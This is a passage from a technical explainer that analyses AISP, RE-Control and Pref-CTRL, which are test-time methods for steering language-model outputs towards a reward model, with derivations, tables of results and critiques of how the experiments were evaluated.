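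In practice, a single round of AISP is best-of-N for any value of λ, because the algorithm returns the best response it has sampled. The weights only affect later rounds.

The candidates, however, differ from those of ordinary best-of-N, which samples responses from the base model's probabilities. AISP's candidates are greedy outputs under random noise. The three-token example from the first section, with a pre-logit of (2, 1) and logits of 2, 1 and 0, shows how much this can matter. Adding noise with σ² = 0.5 to the pre-logit and taking the highest logit gives these probabilities:

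| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling from the base model | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Greedy decoding with noise | 0.841 | 0.159 | 0.0002 |

Token C's probability drops almost to zero. Its logit is always zero here, so it is chosen only when the noise pushes both other logits below zero. More noise would spread the probabilities out, but no value of σ² reproduces the first row.

AISP includes best-of-N with noise-perturbed candidates as a special case, but not ordinary best-of-N. Kanai and colleagues describe it as a generalisation of best-of-N without this qualification. The difference may not matter much in practice, because the two kinds of best-of-N achieved similar rewards in their experiments.

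With a very small λ and many rounds, AISP becomes a local random search. Each round moves the mean to the previous round's best sample and tries random variations on it, even if an earlier round found a better one.

### What the KL penalty compares

In the standard alignment objective, the KL term measures how far the probabilities of responses have moved. AISP's KL term compares two Gaussian distributions of control inputs, one centred on the current means and the other on zero:

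KL(Q_U ‖ P) = Σₜ ‖uₜ‖² / 2σ²

Here ‖uₜ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of uₜ. The penalty depends only on the size of the control inputs, so an input that changes no token receives the same penalty as one of the same size that reverses the meaning of the response.

Greedy decoding turns each sequence of control inputs into one response, and applying the same function to two distributions can't increase the KL divergence between them. The formula therefore gives an upper bound on the KL divergence between the distribution of AISP's sampled responses and the base distribution. But this base distribution comes from greedy decoding with zero-mean noise, which, as the three-token example shows, isn't how the base model normally generates text.

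The bound is also extremely loose. Suppose that all 32 responses in the first round receive the same score, so the scores give no information about which is better. The new mean is a plain average of 32 random draws, and each of its entries has a variance of σ²/32. Summing over all 524,288 entries gives a divergence of about 8,192 nats. If λ is 0.3, the penalty is nearly 2,500 units of reward, far more than any improvement in the response could offset.

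This would also ruin the second round if α were zero. The correction term in the exponent would vary between rollouts with a standard deviation of 128, while a difference of 1 in reward changes the exponent by only 3.3, so the weights would depend almost entirely on chance. Setting α to 0.9999 reduces the standard deviation to about 0.013.

Kanai and colleagues give a different reason for introducing α. They want a strong penalty without a large λ, and they cite the racing-car paper for their claim that a large λ causes numerical instability. But in that paper, Williams and colleagues found the instability when λ is so small that most rollouts have a weight of zero and the plan jumps between solutions instead of settling on one.

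Kanai and colleagues measured how far AISP moves the model's token probabilities. They added the final mean to the pre-logits, sampled one response for each of 100 prompts, and compared each response's probability with and without the added mean. With λ = 0.3 and α = 0.9999, the average divergence was 90.6 nats. Best-of-1,024 diverges from the base model by at most 5.9 nats, by the formula in the first section. The AISP figure doesn't describe the text a user would receive, because it leaves out the noise and the choice of the best response, but it shows that the penalty at this setting allows a large shift in the mean.

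With α fixed at 0.9999, raising λ from 0.1 to 1 cut the divergence from 140.9 to 19.3 nats and hardly changed the reward. Part of the extra divergence at small λ is probably accumulated noise. When one rollout has nearly all the weight, its random perturbations pass almost undiminished into the mean, including those that had no effect on the reward. Averaging many rollouts cancels most of this noise.

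### The update as a gradient step

AISP's update approximates gradient ascent when reward differences are small compared with λ, even though AISP never computes a gradient. The derivation here does not come from Kanai and colleagues' paper.

Write each control input as v = u + ε, where ε is the noise. For small differences, exp(a) is close to 1 + a, so the weight of rollout i is approximately

wᵢ ≈ (1/n) [1 + (rᵢ − r̄)/λ − (1−α) u·(εᵢ − ε̄)/σ²]

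where n is the number of rollouts and r̄ and ε̄ are averages over them. The new mean is the sum of wᵢvᵢ. With many rollouts, the three terms in the brackets contribute as follows:

- The 1 contributes the old mean, u.
- The reward term contributes the covariance between the noise and the reward, divided by λ. For Gaussian noise, this covariance equals σ² times the gradient of the expected reward with respect to u, a result known as Stein's identity.
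- The correction term contributes −(1−α)u, because each entry of the noise has variance σ² and is independent of the others.

Adding them gives

u ← u + (σ²/λ) ∇E[r] − (1−α)u

Here ∇E[r] is the direction in which moving the mean raises the expected reward fastest. The reward has no useful gradient, since it jumps when a token changes and is flat everywhere else. Its average over Gaussian noise is a smooth function of the mean, so ∇E[r] exists, although it can't be determined from a single rollout.

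In the worked update, the linear formula for the weights is a good approximation at λ = 5, where it gives a new mean of 0.280 compared with the exact 0.283. At λ = 0.5, it gives 0.400 instead of 0.503, because the exponential formula puts more weight on the best rollout than the linear one does.

Several papers on MPPI have found the same structure without assuming small differences. *Learning to Optimize in Model Predictive Control* (2022) minimises −log E[exp(−C/λ)], where C is the total cost of a rollout. The gradient can be estimated from the costs alone, and a gradient step of size 1 with fixed covariance is exactly the MPPI update. *An Introduction to Zero-Order Optimization Techniques for Robotics* (2025) describes how Wagener and colleagues derived MPPI in 2019 from mirror descent, a generalisation of gradient descent that allows different measures of distance. *Model Predictive Path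 Integral Control as Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) says that researchers still only partly understand when the update is sure to improve a well-defined objective and how its settings affect stability.

The logarithm makes the objective risk-seeking. For large λ, λ log E[exp(r/λ)] is approximately the expected reward plus 1/(2λ) times the variance of the reward. A mean that always leads to a reward of −2 has a value of −2. One that leads to −1 or −3 with equal probability has the same expected reward, but at λ = 0.5 its value is about −1.34. *An Introduction to Zero-Order Optimization Techniques for Robotics* remarks that this seems odd, since engineers usually want controllers that avoid risk, but that the extra emphasis on low costs helps the optimisation. Risk-seeking suits AISP because AISP keeps only the best response. It also means that if the reward model wrongly gives one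 response a very high score, that response has the most influence on the next round.

### Tuned settings

The last term in the gradient formula pulls the mean back towards zero. If all rewards were equal and rollouts unlimited, each update would multiply the mean by α. Over a whole run, the mean would then shrink by about 3% with α set to 0.999, and by about 0.03% with α set to 0.99999.

The formula also gives the effective price of the KL term. The mean stops moving when the reward gradient balances the pull, which happens where the expected reward minus λ(1−α) KL(Q_U ‖ P) is at a stationary point. The price of a nat is therefore λ(1−α) instead of λ. Kanai and colleagues tuned the settings separately for 12 combinations of language model, reward model and dataset, using two reward models called UltraRM and Eurus:

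| Reward model | σ² | λ | α | λ(1−α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.999 to 0.99999 | 0.000003 to 0.0007 |
| Eurus | 0.5 to 0.7 | 60 to 480 | 0.999 to 0.99999 | 0.0006 to 0.48 |

The λ values differ widely because the two reward models score on different scales. Within each row, the effective penalty varies by a factor of more than 200.

The pull is so weak partly because of how the settings were tuned. Kanai and colleagues chose those that gave the highest reward on ten training prompts, and a penalty for leaving the base model will usually lower that reward. The tuning never chose 0.99, the lowest candidate value of α. To guard against over-optimisation, α has to be set by some measure other than the reward model's score.

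A separate test on 100 prompts, with Llama 3 8B and UltraRM, varied one setting at a time. AISP beat best-of-N at every value of λ from 0.1 to 0.7. But with a small λ, the average reward of each round's samples didn't rise, which suggests that AISP was finding good responses by chance without improving its mean. A noise level σ of about 0.5 worked best. With less noise, the reward soon stopped rising because the samples were too similar, and with more noise, the reward became slightly unstable. Values of α as low as 0.5 kept the mean too close to zero for the search to make much progress.

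### The Gaussian assumption

For a given prefix, the base model always computes the same pre-logit, up to rounding, and AISP adds all of the variation around it. Kanai and colleagues say that AISP assumes the base model's pre-logits follow a Gaussian distribution around the computed value, but this assumption is false if taken literally.

They support the assumption with an argument about the softmax layer. Collect the pre-logits from many contexts and group them by the token that came next. Suppose that the group for token i is Gaussian with mean μᵢ, and that all the groups have the same covariance Σ. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of token i given a pre-logit z is then

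P(i | z) ∝ exp(μᵢᵀΣ⁻¹z − ½μᵢᵀΣ⁻¹μᵢ + log P(i))

The exponent is a linear function of z, so this is a softmax over a linear layer, the same form as a language model's output layer. Researchers have used the same reasoning to model the last hidden states of image classifiers as Gaussian.

The argument is suggestive at best. Pre-logits grouped by next token would lead to a softmax layer if each group were Gaussian, but other exponential-family distributions lead to one too, so the softmax layer doesn't prove that the groups are Gaussian. Each group also contains pre-logits from many contexts, whereas AISP adds noise within one context, a difference Kanai and colleagues note in a footnote.

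AISP can work even if the assumption is false. The weights in step 5 require the probability density of the control inputs, which is known exactly because the software drew them from a Gaussian. A more flexible distribution would need a trained model, such as a normalising flow (a neural network that reshapes simple noise), so AISP would lose its main advantage of requiring no training. The similar results of the two kinds of best-of-N are better evidence that Gaussian noise produces usable candidates than the softmax argument is.

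A more serious concern is that a single Gaussian may not be able to represent the good control inputs. Suppose that a control input of +1 produces one good answer, −1 produces a different but equally good answer, and 0 leaves the model's usual poor answer unchanged. Rollouts at +1 and −1 receive equal weights, so the new mean is 0, which leaves the model unperturbed, and the next round starts where the first one did. The same failure occurs in the car example when the car can pass an obstacle on either side.

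The consequences are milder for text because AISP has stored one of the good answers and can still return it, whereas the car had to carry out the average. Chance also tends to break the tie. If the first round has more samples near +1 than near −1, the mean moves toward +1, and the next round has even more samples there. While the mean stays near zero, AISP loses efficiency because it does no more than best-of-N.

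Kanai and colleagues list the use of a plain Gaussian among AISP's limitations. Importance sampling converges to the mean of the optimal distribution as the number of samples grows, but AISP needs more samples if that distribution is far from Gaussian. They add that independent noise at each position ignores the connections between successive pre-logits. MPPI researchers have addressed the first problem by keeping several plans at once and the second by drawing noise that changes slowly over time. Kanai and colleagues left such extensions for later work and describe the plain Gaussian as an initial step.

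## What the AISP experiments found

Kanai and colleagues tested AISP on the language models Llama 3 8B, Vicuna 7B and Gemma 3 4B. These models are small and, by late 2026, old, so the results are weak evidence of how AISP would work on the strongest current models. The reward models UltraRM and Eurus guided the search. UltraRM has 13 billion parameters, more than any of the language models, and Eurus has 7 billion.

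The test prompts were 1,000 random entries from each of two datasets. SHP (Stanford Human Preferences) contains questions and replies from Reddit. HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic, contains conversations in which annotators compared answers for helpfulness or harmlessness. Responses could be at most 128 tokens long, or about 100 English words.

Kanai and colleagues ran AISP for 32 rounds of 32 rollouts and compared it mainly with best-of-1,024, which generates the same number of responses. They tested two versions of best-of-N. The ordinary version uses top-p sampling, which draws each token from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The other uses the noise-perturbed candidates described in the previous section but keeps the mean at zero throughout. Comparing this version with AISP shows how much updating the mean helps.

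The team tuned each method on only ten training prompts. Because the test prompts were separate, a poor choice of settings would have lowered AISP's results rather than raised them. The range of settings tried for ordinary best-of-N is a bigger concern. The decoding temperature went no higher than 1.0 and p no higher than 0.95, but with 1,024 draws to choose from, a more random sampler might have produced better top responses.

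### Average rewards

These are the average rewards over three runs. Higher is better, so −1 beats −2.

| Language model | Reward model in the search | Dataset | Best-of-1,024, ordinary | Best-of-1,024, noise | AISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | UltraRM | SHP | −2.38 | −2.30 | −1.39 |
| Llama 3 8B | UltraRM | HH-RLHF | −2.62 | −2.60 | −2.45 |
| Vicuna 7B | UltraRM | SHP | −1.78 | −1.94 | −1.46 |
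| Vicuna 7B | UltraRM | HH-RLHF | −3.08 | −3.02 | −2.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | UltraRM | SHP | −3.43 | −3.29 | −2.39 |
| Gemma 3 4B | UltraRM | HH-RLHF | −2.60 | −2.35 | −2.18 |
| Llama 3 8B | Eurus | SHP | −6.42 | −7.22 | −6.17 |
| Llama 3 8B | Eurus | HH-RLHF | −5.02 | −4.91 | −4.96 |
| Vicuna 7B | Eurus | SHP | −3.83 | −4.09 | −3.72 |
| Vicuna 7B | Eurus | HH-RLHF | −3.71 | −3.77 | −3.65 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Eurus | SHP | −6.45 | −6.30 | −5.78 |
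| Gemma 3 4B | Eurus | HH-RLHF | −4.82 | −4.84 | −4.80 |

AISP had the highest average in 11 of the 12 settings. Best-of-N with noise did slightly better in the other, Llama 3 with Eurus on HH-RLHF. AISP's standard deviation between runs was at most 0.05, which is smaller than its lead on SHP. On HH-RLHF with Eurus, the differences are too small to tell the methods apart.

With Llama 3 and UltraRM, the updates raised the score by 0.91 on SHP, measured as the difference between AISP and best-of-N with noise, but by only 0.15 on HH-RLHF. The paper does not explain why the gain differs between the datasets. One possibility is that 1,024 independent samples already come close to the best score that a 128-token answer to an HH-RLHF prompt can get, which would leave little room for a better search to improve the result.

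Kanai and colleagues also measured diversity, which falls when a response repeats phrases, and coherence, which is the similarity between embeddings of the prompt and the response. AISP scored close to best-of-N on both, and sometimes higher. With Llama 3 and UltraRM on SHP, AISP scored 0.773 for diversity and 0.626 for coherence, compared with 0.693 and 0.623 for ordinary best-of-N. AISP therefore didn't raise the reward by producing repetitive or irrelevant text, though neither measure would detect a fluent but wrong answer.

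Two further baselines were RE-Control, which follows the gradient of a trained value function, and ARGS, which Maxim Khanov and colleagues published in 2024. At each position, ARGS appends each of the most likely tokens (32 in this test) to the text so far and scores the result with the reward model. It multiplies the score by a weight, adds it to the token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. ARGS did badly in this test: its best average was −3.94, and the other 11 ranged from −7.08 to −14.1.

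Kanai and colleagues attribute this to the reward models, which were trained to score finished responses and are unreliable on fragments. That is surely part of the reason, but the tuning also looks faulty. The smallest candidate weight, 0.00001, amounts to plain greedy decoding with UltraRM's scores. Yet with Vicuna and UltraRM on SHP, the chosen weight gave a coherence of 0.066, compared with 0.658 for best-of-N. Plain greedy decoding would be unlikely to produce text so unrelated to the prompt. The comparison shows that ARGS is a poor match for these reward models, but it is weak evidence of how well ARGS can do with a suitable one.

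### The size of the gain

Kanai and colleagues say that AISP achieved "up to about 40% improvement" over ordinary best-of-N, but this percentage depends on the reward model's arbitrary zero point. The figure comes from the first row of the table, where the reward rose by 0.99 from −2.38, and 0.99 is 42% of 2.38. Adding a constant to every UltraRM score would change the percentage but leave the difference of 0.99 the same. If the constant were 10, the same responses would score 7.62 and 8.61, an improvement of 13%. If it were 2.5, they would score 0.12 and 1.11, an improvement of 825%.

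Under the Bradley–Terry model, if UltraRM's scores are well calibrated, annotators should prefer a response that scores 0.99 higher about 73% of the time. For the difference of 0.17 on HH-RLHF, they should prefer the higher-scoring response about 54% of the time. These are only rough predictions for the whole experiment because the score difference varies from prompt to prompt.

As an outside check, GPT-4 scored the responses from AISP and ordinary best-of-N to each of 100 random prompts. The table gives the percentages of AISP wins, draws and best-of-N wins, averaged over three trials.

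| Language model and reward model | SHP: AISP / draw / best-of-N | HH-RLHF: AISP / draw / best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, UltraRM | 51.3 / 6.7 / 42.0 | 41.0 / 18.0 / 41.0 |
| Vicuna 7B, UltraRM | 35.3 / 30.3 / 34.3 | 25.0 / 50.0 / 25.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B, UltraRM | 53.0 / 5.7 / 41.3 | 44.0 / 19.3 / 36.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, Eurus | 47.0 / 7.7 / 45.3 | 46.3 / 10.0 / 43.7 |
| Vicuna 7B, Eurus | 36.0 / 36.0 / 28.0 | 32.3 / 34.7 / 33.0 |
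| Gemma 3 4B, Eurus | 52.7 / 8.3 / 39.0 | 47.3 / 11.0 / 41.7 |

AISP won more often than it lost in nine settings, tied in two and lost slightly more often in one. With Llama 3 and UltraRM on SHP, it won 55% of the comparisons that had a winner, well below the 73% predicted from the reward difference. With the same models on HH-RLHF, it tied exactly, although its average reward was higher.

With so few prompts, most of these leads could be due to chance. The lead of 51.3% to 42.0% is 9.3 percentage points, and its standard error would be about 5.6 points even if the three trials covered 300 different prompts. Averaging across the settings reduces the noise. On SHP, AISP won 45.9% and lost 38.3% on average, which is hard to attribute to chance alone. On HH-RLHF, it won 39.3% and lost 36.9%, which is compatible with no difference.

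The order of the answers may also have favoured AISP. The paper's template for GPT-4 puts AISP's answer first, and there is no mention of a second pass with the order reversed. Language models used as judges often favour an answer because of its position. The template includes an instruction not to let the order affect the judgement, but this is a weaker safeguard than swapping the answers.

### One reward model as both guide and judge

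UltraRM produced all the scores in the table of average rewards, including those where Eurus guided the search. Kanai and colleagues say they used UltraRM for the final evaluation, and the scores are consistent with that. The best λ for Eurus was between 60 and 480, so its scores must differ between responses by far more than the few units in the table.

In the UltraRM rows, UltraRM both chose the winning response and graded it. A method that searches harder for responses with high UltraRM scores will do better on this test even if those scores are wrong. The Eurus rows are a fairer test because the model that graded the responses wasn't used in the search. AISP's average lead over ordinary best-of-N was 0.53 in the UltraRM rows and 0.20 in the Eurus rows.

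GPT-4's judgements give little support to the possibility that some of the lost gain was real quality that UltraRM's scores reflect and Eurus's don't. AISP's average lead in GPT-4's comparisons was about 5 percentage points whichever reward model guided the search, although UltraRM's scores showed a much larger improvement in the responses it had helped to select. The win rates are too noisy to be conclusive, but we would expect this pattern if part of the gain in the UltraRM rows came from exploiting UltraRM's errors.

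*Sample, Don't Search* reports that over-optimisation of this kind often makes the results of test-time search against a reward model worse as the search uses more computation. The AISP experiments can't show whether that happened, because GPT-4 judged only the final responses. Having GPT-4 or human annotators compare the best response after 4, 8, 16 and 32 rounds would show whether quality kept rising with the reward model's score.

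### Programming, arithmetic and factual questions

Kanai and colleagues also ran AISP and best-of-1,024 on four benchmarks that measure success without a reward model, using Llama 3 8B and the settings they had tuned for SHP. A reward model still guided the search. They used Eurus for the arithmetic problems and the longer programming test, and UltraRM for the others.

| Benchmark | Measure | AISP | Best-of-1,024 |
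|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, up to 128 tokens | Programs that pass the tests | 41.4% | 34.1% |
| HumanEval, up to 1,024 tokens | Programs that pass the tests | 43.9% | 39.0% |
| GSM8K | Correct answers | 67.5% | 66.0% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Win rate | 2.86% | 2.24% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Win rate adjusted for length | 5.64% | 3.95% |
| TruthfulQA | Closer to true than to false answers, by BLEU | 0.426 | 0.424 |
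| TruthfulQA | Closer to true than to false answers, by ROUGE-1 | 0.479 | 0.458 |

AISP's clearest success was on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, where it solved 68 and best-of-N solved 56. Programs are scored by whether they pass tests, so this gain can't come from exploiting flaws in a reward model. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens and switching the reward model to Eurus reduced the lead to eight problems. This is the paper's only evidence about long responses, and because the reward model also changed, we can't tell how much of the reduction came from length.

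The HumanEval scores also suggest that UltraRM was the bottleneck. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, the candidates probably included a working program far more often than 34% or 41% of the time. If so, many failures occurred because UltraRM scored a program that didn't work above one that did, and better sampling can't correct that.

The differences on the other benchmarks were smaller. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the difference of 1.5 percentage points is about 20 of roughly 1,300 problems. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a language model to compare each response with one from a much stronger model, so low win rates are normal for Llama 3 8B. AISP's lead of 0.62 points in unadjusted win rate is about one standard error (0.59 for AISP and 0.52 for best-of-N). On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions, the leads on the two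 measures of word overlap were 0.002 and 0.021.

Every difference favours AISP, which is some evidence for the method, but the programming result may not generalise. Entesari and colleagues later tested AISP with other reward signals. It beat best-of-N on SHP with all four models they tried, but did worse in five of six comparisons on MBPP+, another set of programming problems.

### How the reward rises from round to round

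Kanai and colleagues plotted rewards over the 32 rounds for 100 random prompts, giving best-of-N another 32 samples for each round of AISP. AISP started behind and later overtook best-of-N. It started behind because after the first round it draws samples near the ones that scored well, which reduces variety before its mean has moved far enough to compensate. Best-of-N keeps drawing independent samples, which help a lot at first but less over time because each new record is harder to beat.

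The average and best rewards within each round also rose. This is better evidence of learning than a rise in the best score so far, which can never fall. It means the updates improved the distribution AISP samples from, so its gains don't come only from keeping a lucky response.

At first this distribution is close to the model's normal behaviour. The paper reports that about 10% of tokens flipped in the early rounds, meaning that the control input changed which token the model output at those positions. That would be about 13 changes in a 128-token response, and since each one affects all the later text, rollouts can still differ widely.

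Since AISP overtakes best-of-N only after some rounds, its advantage depends on the length of the run. Kanai and colleagues repeated the comparison with 16 rounds of AISP and best-of-512:

| Language model and reward model | SHP: best-of-512 | SHP: AISP | HH-RLHF: best-of-512 | HH-RLHF: AISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, UltraRM | −3.81 | −3.46 | −5.07 | −5.08 |
| Vicuna 7B, UltraRM | −2.58 | −2.55 | −4.78 | −4.74 |
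| Gemma 3 4B, UltraRM | −4.92 | −4.41 | −5.24 | −5.24 |
| Llama 3 8B, Eurus | −6.88 | −6.95 | −5.42 | −5.13 |
| Vicuna 7B, Eurus | −4.25 | −4.16 | −4.87 | −4.87 |
| Gemma 3 4B, Eurus | −7.36 | −7.03 | −5.35 | −5.38 |

They conclude that AISP's rewards are higher in this setting too. AISP leads in seven of the 12 comparisons, ties with best-of-N in two, and trails it in three. On HH-RLHF, the methods' rewards are nearly equal except with Llama 3 and Eurus.

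The two sets of results don't seem to be comparable, so they can't be combined to show that AISP's lead grows between round 16 and round 32. With Llama 3 and UltraRM on HH-RLHF, best-of-N scored −2.62 with 1,024 samples and −5.07 with 512. Halving the number of samples should lower the score by far less than that. If the rewards for a prompt follow a bell curve, the best of 1,024 is on average only 0.2 standard deviations above the best of 512. A drop of 2.45 would need a standard deviation of about 12, which would put the base model's average reward at about −42. Even the worst method in the main comparison averaged −14.1, so something besides the number of samples must have differed between the two experiments. The reward curves are therefore better evidence that AISP needs time to get ahead. Kanai and colleagues expect the gap to widen beyond 32 rounds, but they didn't run AISP for longer.

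In the previous section's sensitivity test, AISP beat best-of-N at every λ. The test covered only Llama 3 with UltraRM on SHP, a combination where AISP's lead was among the largest.

### Reward against KL divergence

AISP has two settings, λ and α, that control how close it stays to the base model, which matters when the reward model is imperfect. Kanai and colleagues measured their effect on 100 SHP prompts, again with Llama 3 and UltraRM. The third column of this table is the effective penalty, derived in the previous section, per nat of KL divergence between the control-input distributions.

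| λ | α | λ(1−α) | KL divergence (nats) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9999 | 0.00001 | 140.9 | −2.15 |
| 0.3 | 0.9999 | 0.00003 | 90.6 | −2.13 |
| 1 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 19.3 | −2.12 |
| 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.003 | 18.9 | −2.75 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 2.98 | −3.37 |

The divergence falls as its effective penalty rises. Raising λ to 1 lowers the divergence with almost no loss of reward. Reducing it further, from 19.3 nats to 2.98, lowers the reward by 1.25 units.

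The two settings with a divergence near 19 nats have rewards of −2.12 and −2.75, so the way the divergence is reduced affects the reward. Raising λ mainly removes noise from the mean, whereas lowering α also shrinks the part that raises the reward. These results suggest raising λ first, but five settings on one pair of models are weak evidence for a general rule. The main experiments did not test such a large λ, because the tuning range for UltraRM only went up to 0.7.

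ARGS diverged from the base model by 78.8 nats and earned a reward of −5.11. Three of AISP's settings did better on both measures, so Kanai and colleagues conclude that AISP can achieve a good trade-off. The more important comparison is with best-of-N, but they give no divergence for it because it has no next-token distribution to compare with the base model's. The only figure available is the upper bound of 5.9 nats given in the previous section.

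Even the AISP setting measured at 2.98 nats from the base model may be no closer to it than best-of-N is, because the measurement leaves out AISP's final choice of the best response. Comparing rewards doesn't settle the question either, because the prompts were different. With λ = 0.3 and α = 0.9999, AISP scored −2.13 on these 100 prompts and −1.39 on the 1,000 in the main test.

### Computing time

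AISP's updates add little time. On one Nvidia A100 graphics processor, with all responses fixed at 128 tokens, a round of AISP with 32 rollouts took 7.75 seconds, about 1% longer than the 7.68 seconds best-of-N took to generate and score 32 responses.

AISP is slow because it runs many rounds in sequence. At that speed, 32 rounds take a little over four minutes, and the language model generates about 131,000 tokens to produce one answer of up to 128. Best-of-1,024 takes just as long on a single processor, but its responses are independent of one another, so 32 processors working in parallel would finish in about eight seconds. AISP's rounds are sequential because the second can't start until the reward model has scored the first, and so on. Extra processors can therefore shorten each round but can't run the rounds at the same time.

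When many prompts are waiting, AISP can process several at once, which Kanai and colleagues call batched AISP. Suppose there are eight prompts and the hardware can generate 128 responses at a time. Best-of-128 spends one round on each prompt and finishes in eight rounds. Batched AISP generates 16 responses per prompt in each round, so each prompt also gets 128 responses after eight rounds. The total work is the same, but after each of the first seven rounds, AISP can use the earlier responses to guide the next ones.

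The team compared four such arrangements with best-of-128 on 100 SHP prompts, using Llama 3 and UltraRM:

| Prompts in a batch | Rollouts per prompt in each round | Rounds | Higher reward than best-of-128? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 8 | Yes |
| 16 | 8 | 16 | Yes |
| 32 | 4 | 32 | Yes |
| 64 | 2 | 64 | No |

Four rollouts per round were enough. With two, each update is a weighted average of two random draws, so the new mean is mostly noise. It is surprising that four suffice for a plan of over half a million numbers, and this is some of the better evidence that the updates pick up something useful. The scores again come from the reward model that guided the search.

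A batch takes as long as its longest prompt, so batching prompts of different lengths wastes time. In a timing test with four prompts in a batch and eight rollouts each, AISP took 9.35 seconds per prompt, 37% longer than the 6.83 seconds for best-of-32. Sorting the prompts by length before batching them reduced AISP's time to 7.38 seconds, 8% longer than best-of-32.

Batched AISP has the same throughput as best-of-128 but a longer average wait. In the example with eight prompts, best-of-128 returns one answer per round, so the average wait is 4.5 rounds. Batched AISP returns all eight answers after the eighth round. Sorting by length also requires a stock of prompts. Batched AISP is therefore better suited to jobs with thousands of prompts available in advance, such as producing training data overnight, than to a chat service where each user is waiting for a reply.

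## RE-Control and Pref-CTRL, which follow the gradient of a learned value function

AISP gets no feedback until a response is complete, so it needs many complete responses to find a good one. RE-Control instead trains a small neural network, the value function, to predict the final reward from the hidden state partway through a response. At each token, RE-Control moves the pre-logit in the direction that raises the predicted reward. It generates only one response per prompt.

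Kong, Wang and colleagues introduced RE-Control in *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing* in June 2024, 16 months before AISP, and presented it at NeurIPS that year. They describe it as the first study of optimal control for editing a language model's hidden states. Earlier work had added the same vector at every position or used control theory to choose prompts. AISP kept RE-Control's idea of adding a control input to the pre-logit but replaced the trained network with sampling.

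### Training the value function

Kong and colleagues treat the text so far, as the model stores it internally, as the state of a dynamical system. The randomly sampled token plays the part of the noise. The reward is zero until the response ends, and the aim is to choose control inputs that maximise

expected reward − λ Σₜ ‖uₜ‖²

Up to a constant factor, the penalty is the same as AISP's. The team trained the value function V in three steps:

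1. Generate one response to each training prompt with the unmodified model. SHP has 349,000 training prompts and HH-RLHF has 161,000.
2. Save the pre-logit at every token, and score the finished response with a reward model.
3. Train V so that its prediction at the last token matches the reward, and its prediction at every earlier token matches its own prediction one token later.

The third step enforces the Bellman equation, V(sₜ) = E[V(sₜ₊₁)], where s is the state. If half the continuations of a prefix would score −2 and the other half −6, the prefix's value should be −4. With only one response per prompt, the training data rarely contains the same prefix continued in two ways, so the network has to learn such averages from similar states in different responses.

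The value network has two layers for SHP and two or three for HH-RLHF, depending on the language model. Its only input is the pre-logit, although the theory requires the full state. For 349,000 responses of 128 tokens, the pre-logits of a 7-billion-parameter model take up about 366 GB at half precision.

V predicts the reward assuming that the unmodified model will write the rest of the response. Reinforcement learning methods commonly alternate between estimating the value of the current behaviour and improving that behaviour. Kong and colleagues do only one round of this, to stay close to the original model. The predictions therefore don't account for the steering that RE-Control will apply to later tokens.

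### Gradient ascent at every token

To generate a token, RE-Control computes the pre-logit zₜ, sets uₜ to zero and repeats this update n times:

uₜ ← uₜ + α ∇V(zₜ + uₜ)

Here α is the step size and ∇V is the direction in which V rises fastest. RE-Control then samples a token from softmax(W(zₜ + uₜ) + b) and moves to the next position. The gradient passes only through the small value network, so it doesn't need the reward model at this stage.

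In the three-token example from the first section, the pre-logit is (2, 1) and the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the gradient of V is (−0.1, 0.3) everywhere nearby, five updates with α = 1 give u = (−0.5, 1.5). The probabilities become 0.254, 0.690 and 0.057, so B is now the most likely token.

The update has no penalty term, so Kong and colleagues rely on limiting the size and number of steps to keep u small. With Vicuna 7B, they used 50 updates with a step size of 1 on SHP and 30 with a step size of 0.5 on HH-RLHF.

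### Results in 2024

GPT-4 compared each response with the answer people had preferred in the dataset, with the two shown in random order. The table also includes a much simpler method, which adds a sentence to the prompt asking for helpful, detailed and polite answers. The rewards for the two datasets come from different reward models, so they are not comparable.

| Model and dataset | Reward: unsteered / prompting / RE-Control | Win rate: unsteered / prompting / RE-Control |
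|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, HH-RLHF | 5.89 / 5.91 / 6.21 | 57.6% / 66.0% / 75.6% |
| Falcon 7B, HH-RLHF | 3.44 / 4.01 / 3.51 | 42.3% / 52.3% / 58.0% |
| Vicuna 7B, SHP | −5.68 / −4.83 / −5.38 | 40.3% / 56.6% / 58.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, SHP | −4.64 / −4.45 / −4.39 | 56.3% / 59.6% / 71.0% |

RE-Control had the highest win rate of the three in every row, and combining it with the extra sentence raised the win rate further. But in two of the four settings, the extra sentence alone raised the reward by more than RE-Control did. With Falcon, RE-Control increased the reward by only 0.07 but the win rate by nearly 16 percentage points, and the paper doesn't explain the mismatch.

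RE-Control was also fast. On 1,000 SHP prompts with Vicuna, it took 0.21 hours, compared with 0.13 for the unsteered model. Controlled decoding, which scores several candidate tokens at each position, took 14 to 22 hours. Kong and colleagues didn't compare RE-Control with best-of-N, the simplest way to use extra inference time, so these results don't show whether RE-Control would beat it given the same amount of time.

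Too much gradient ascent damaged the text. As the number of updates grew, the reward rose, fell and rose again, while diversity and coherence dropped almost to zero. In a separate test, the win rate as judged by GPT-4 rose with more updates and then declined. The team therefore chose α and n by the sum of reward, diversity and coherence on 1,000 held-out training prompts. This guards against such damage better than tuning on reward alone, which is how Kanai and colleagues tuned AISP.

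### Pref-CTRL

RE-Control trains its value function on reward scores and does not use the pairs of preferred and rejected answers in SHP and HH-RLHF. *Pref-CTRL* (Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi, April 2026) adds two terms to the training loss to use these pairs. Its gradient ascent is the same as RE-Control's.

The first term is the margin loss:

−log σ(V(preferred) − V(rejected))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), and V is evaluated at the last token of each answer. This is the Bradley–Terry loss that developers use to train reward models. If V gives the preferred answer −1 and the rejected one −3, the loss is 0.13; if the values are swapped, it is 2.13.

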